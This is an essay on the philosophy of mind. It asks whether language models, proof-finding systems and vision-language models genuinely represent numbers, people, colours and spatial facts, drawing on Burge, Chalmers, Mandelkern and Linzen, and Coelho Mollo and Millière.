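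A system can produce a correct proof whether or not it represents numbers. Lean's checker compares each step with formal rules, and we can explain what it does without supposing that it represents anything. Such an explanation is less plausible for the system that found the proof, because the rules determine which steps are allowed but not which are worth trying. Suppose researchers found that a system used the same internal state for one function in several notations, and chose its steps according to that function's properties. The simplest explanation for some failed attempts might then be that the system had got a property wrong. Accuracy would help explain the system's behavior in the way Burge requires, but in thought instead of perception. The finished proofs do not show whether the systems work this way.

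### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the claim that a being can think only if it can sense or once could. He imagines a "pure thinker", which has never had senses or mental imagery but can judge that one plus one is two. Such a being seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

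One possible reason to think that all representation requires perception is Burge's anti-individualism. Chalmers accepts that even the concept *two* can depend on a thinker's surroundings, for example when the thinker borrows it from other speakers, but he sees no reason why it always must. Burge might not be persuaded by an argument from what we can conceive, since he looks to science to find out what represents. Still, anyone who holds that all representation requires perception needs a reason that applies to arithmetic, and Burge's argument about sensory systems does not provide one.

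Chalmers then supposes that the pure thinker can also read and write. It could now learn about Barack Obama, as people do from newspapers. It would have only a partial grasp of *red* and perhaps only a mathematical conception of space, and it could not think "that one" about an object in view. These limits fit Burge's claim about the physical world fairly well, since perception normally supplies what the thinker lacks. Chalmers does not argue that existing language models think.

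### Borrowing reference from people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because its history leads back to him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would refer to nobody.

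A language model that learned from the same sentence could also write that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They take its ordinary use of language as some evidence that it belongs, but not as proof.

Burge's work partly supports this view. In his best-known example, a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis, because he relies on other people for the meaning of the word. But the patient is already a thinker. A photocopy of Luke's message also contains a word that refers to Peano, and nobody concludes that the photocopier represents him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly finds that an account based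 on inherited history of use does not fully describe reference.

People also have to perceive words before they can learn from them. Burge once thought that knowledge gained from others could be independent of perception, but he later called this a mistake. A reader recognises "water" in different handwriting, and a listener in different voices. A text-only model usually receives the word as the same code number each time, so it doesn't have to recognise the word across such differences.

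In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever defend inherited reference but argue that existing theories are too closely modelled on humans to fit AI. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may already apply. Cappelen and Dever (2024) still argue that what gives the states of AI systems their content will be partly alien.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject inherited meaning altogether. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if everyone listening can see a cricket bat there. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its sentence means. This argument has less force for Lean, whose published rules fix what each expression means. It also concerns only a model's words, and the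 model might have internal states about bats even if its sentences meant nothing.

### Content from training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether those internal states, which are vectors (lists of numbers), can be about something in the world without an interpreter. They argue that a vector must carry information about the thing, and that training must have favoured it for doing so.

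They accept that the information can come through other people, as most people's information about enriched uranium does. The function is harder to establish, because a model that learns to predict the next token succeeds or fails only at matching text. They think later training can supply a standard outside the text. In this training, people rank the model's answers, partly for truthfulness. A second program learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the model towards answers that the program scores highly.

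The rankings, like labels for photographs, depend on what people believe. If most people prefer a popular error, training favours it. The model then misrepresents the facts only if its function is to give true answers rather than answers that people accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière liken frequent errors to a prey animal's false alarms. But a false alarm uses up some of the animal's energy, while training does not penalise the model for an error that people share. Training with a proof checker would avoid this problem, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, whatever people believe.

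Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the connection between a representation and the world is what matters, but argues the problem is still unsolved. Either way, a model could meet both conditions and still fall below Burge's threshold, as sensory registration does.

### One situation in many wordings

A text-only model might come closer to the threshold if its states tracked the same situation across different wordings. The text would then be the proximal stimulation, and differences in wording would correspond to differences in lighting in vision.

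| Sentence | Order from left to right |
|---|---|
| The cup is left of the plate. | cup, plate |
| The plate is right of the cup. | cup, plate |
| The plate is left of the cup. | plate, cup |

The sentences in the top and bottom rows contain the same words. A system that only counted words would group them together, while one that tracked how the words were arranged would group the top two.

Models trained to predict legal moves in board games are a real example. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe them in a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. These models can encode the position on the board in a way that affects which moves they predict. In chess, White can advance the queen's pawn and then the neighbouring bishop's pawn, or the other way round, and reach the same position if Black's replies are the same. A model that tracks the position should encode the same board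 state after either sequence, and a different one when the position is different.

But the model faces no underdetermination problem, because the full list of moves determines the position. Ordinary writing is often ambiguous. In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees Maya from a distance, and "she was wearing her red glasses". Either woman could be the one wearing the glasses. A model can settle on the likelier reading, much as a visual system settles on the likelier scene. But the correct reading is the one the writer meant, even if the writer is wrong about who wore the glasses.

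The most important difference from perception is that constancy across paraphrases tracks what the writer claimed, whereas lightness constancy, when it works, tracks the surface that reflected the light. People can reword a false report as easily as a true one. If the cup is really to the right of the plate, every paraphrase of "the cup is left of the plate" should still produce the same state in the model.

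A model that weighed conflicting reports would do better. Suppose two witnesses who are each right 80% of the time say that the cup is on the left, and one who is right 95% of the time says that it is on the right. If their errors are independent and both arrangements are equally likely beforehand, the odds are

right : left = (0.95 / 0.05) : (0.80 / 0.20)² = 19 : 16

A model that favoured "right" would be following the evidence about the cup rather than the more common statement. Burge would probably call this inference. Such inference could still give a model states that are accurate or inaccurate about the cup, but they would not be percepts.

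### Colours and maps learned from text

Language models recover some of the structure of the physical world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' arrangement of colour words to CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different colours look. The two arrangements corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several related results. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and it produced good codes for other names. Bastien Liétard and colleagues recovered the coordinates of cities and countries from models more accurately than chance, and larger models did better. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines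 from the activity of Llama 2 models. Their results held up when they changed the prompts, which is modest evidence of constancy across wordings.

Text can contain this structure because people write about similar colours in similar ways, and mention neighbouring places together. But structure alone doesn't determine what the words refer to. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue were evenly spaced around a circle, and a model had only the distances between them. Turning the circle by a quarter, so that "red" stood for yellow, "yellow" for green and so on, would preserve every distance. Eight of the 24 ways of pairing the four words with the four hues would fit those distances equally well. Real colour space is less regular, which rules out many alternatives, but other sets of things could still share its structure.

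In these experiments, the researchers supplied the missing connection. Liétard, Gurnee and their colleagues trained their probes on real coordinates. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples, and in a separate test with directions on a grid, it could adjust even when they rotated the grid. This shows that GPT-3 captured the relations between directions well, but the examples determined which way was "north". The RGB codes in the colour test were also text, so that test connected words with numbers, which people and screens connect with colours.

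Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that matching structure is not enough for reference, because such matches are too easy to find. They think it can contribute to reference when a state also has the right causes and history. They make a possible exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they are used. Parts of mathematics may be similar, which would help explain how a system could think about numbers but not yet about red.

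### Adding images

In many vision-language models, an encoder turns an image into vectors, and another step converts these into the format the language model uses for words. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear conversion was often enough for the language model to produce accurate captions. This suggests that the language model's representations were already structured much like the encoder's.

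Images can also supply connections that text leaves out. In the example of the four hues, connecting "red" with red surfaces reduces the eight possible pairings to two, and connecting "yellow" with yellow surfaces leaves one. A camera in the room photographs a particular cup, so the model could have something like the "this" in Burge's "this F". If the cup has moved since someone described it, the image can show that the description is out of date.

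Image input does not guarantee constancy. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model given pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. They also imagine a device that records everything a person senses and does in a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. They think this model would have no more direct access to the world than a text-only model.

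The recordings would show the same plate as different ellipses from different angles, and a model could predict the next view better by tracking the plate's shape and the viewpoint separately. A writer normally just reports that the plate is round, because the writer's visual system has already dealt with the changing ellipses. Training on text alone therefore does much less to encourage the shape constancy that matters to Burge.

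Chalmers suggests that multimodal models might fully grasp concepts such as *red* if they had sensory experience, but he thinks it far from obvious that they have it. Burge's test doesn't depend on this, since he thinks perception can occur without consciousness. A more direct test is to show a model photographs of white paper under lamps of different colours. If the encoder does not allow for the lighting, the model may connect "red" with reddish pixels and treat white paper under a red lamp as red. Some recent models' scores on colour and material suggest that they partly avoid this mistake. Researchers could also check whether the word "white" and white paper under every lamp produce the same internal state, and whether pink paper that sends the camera the same light does not.
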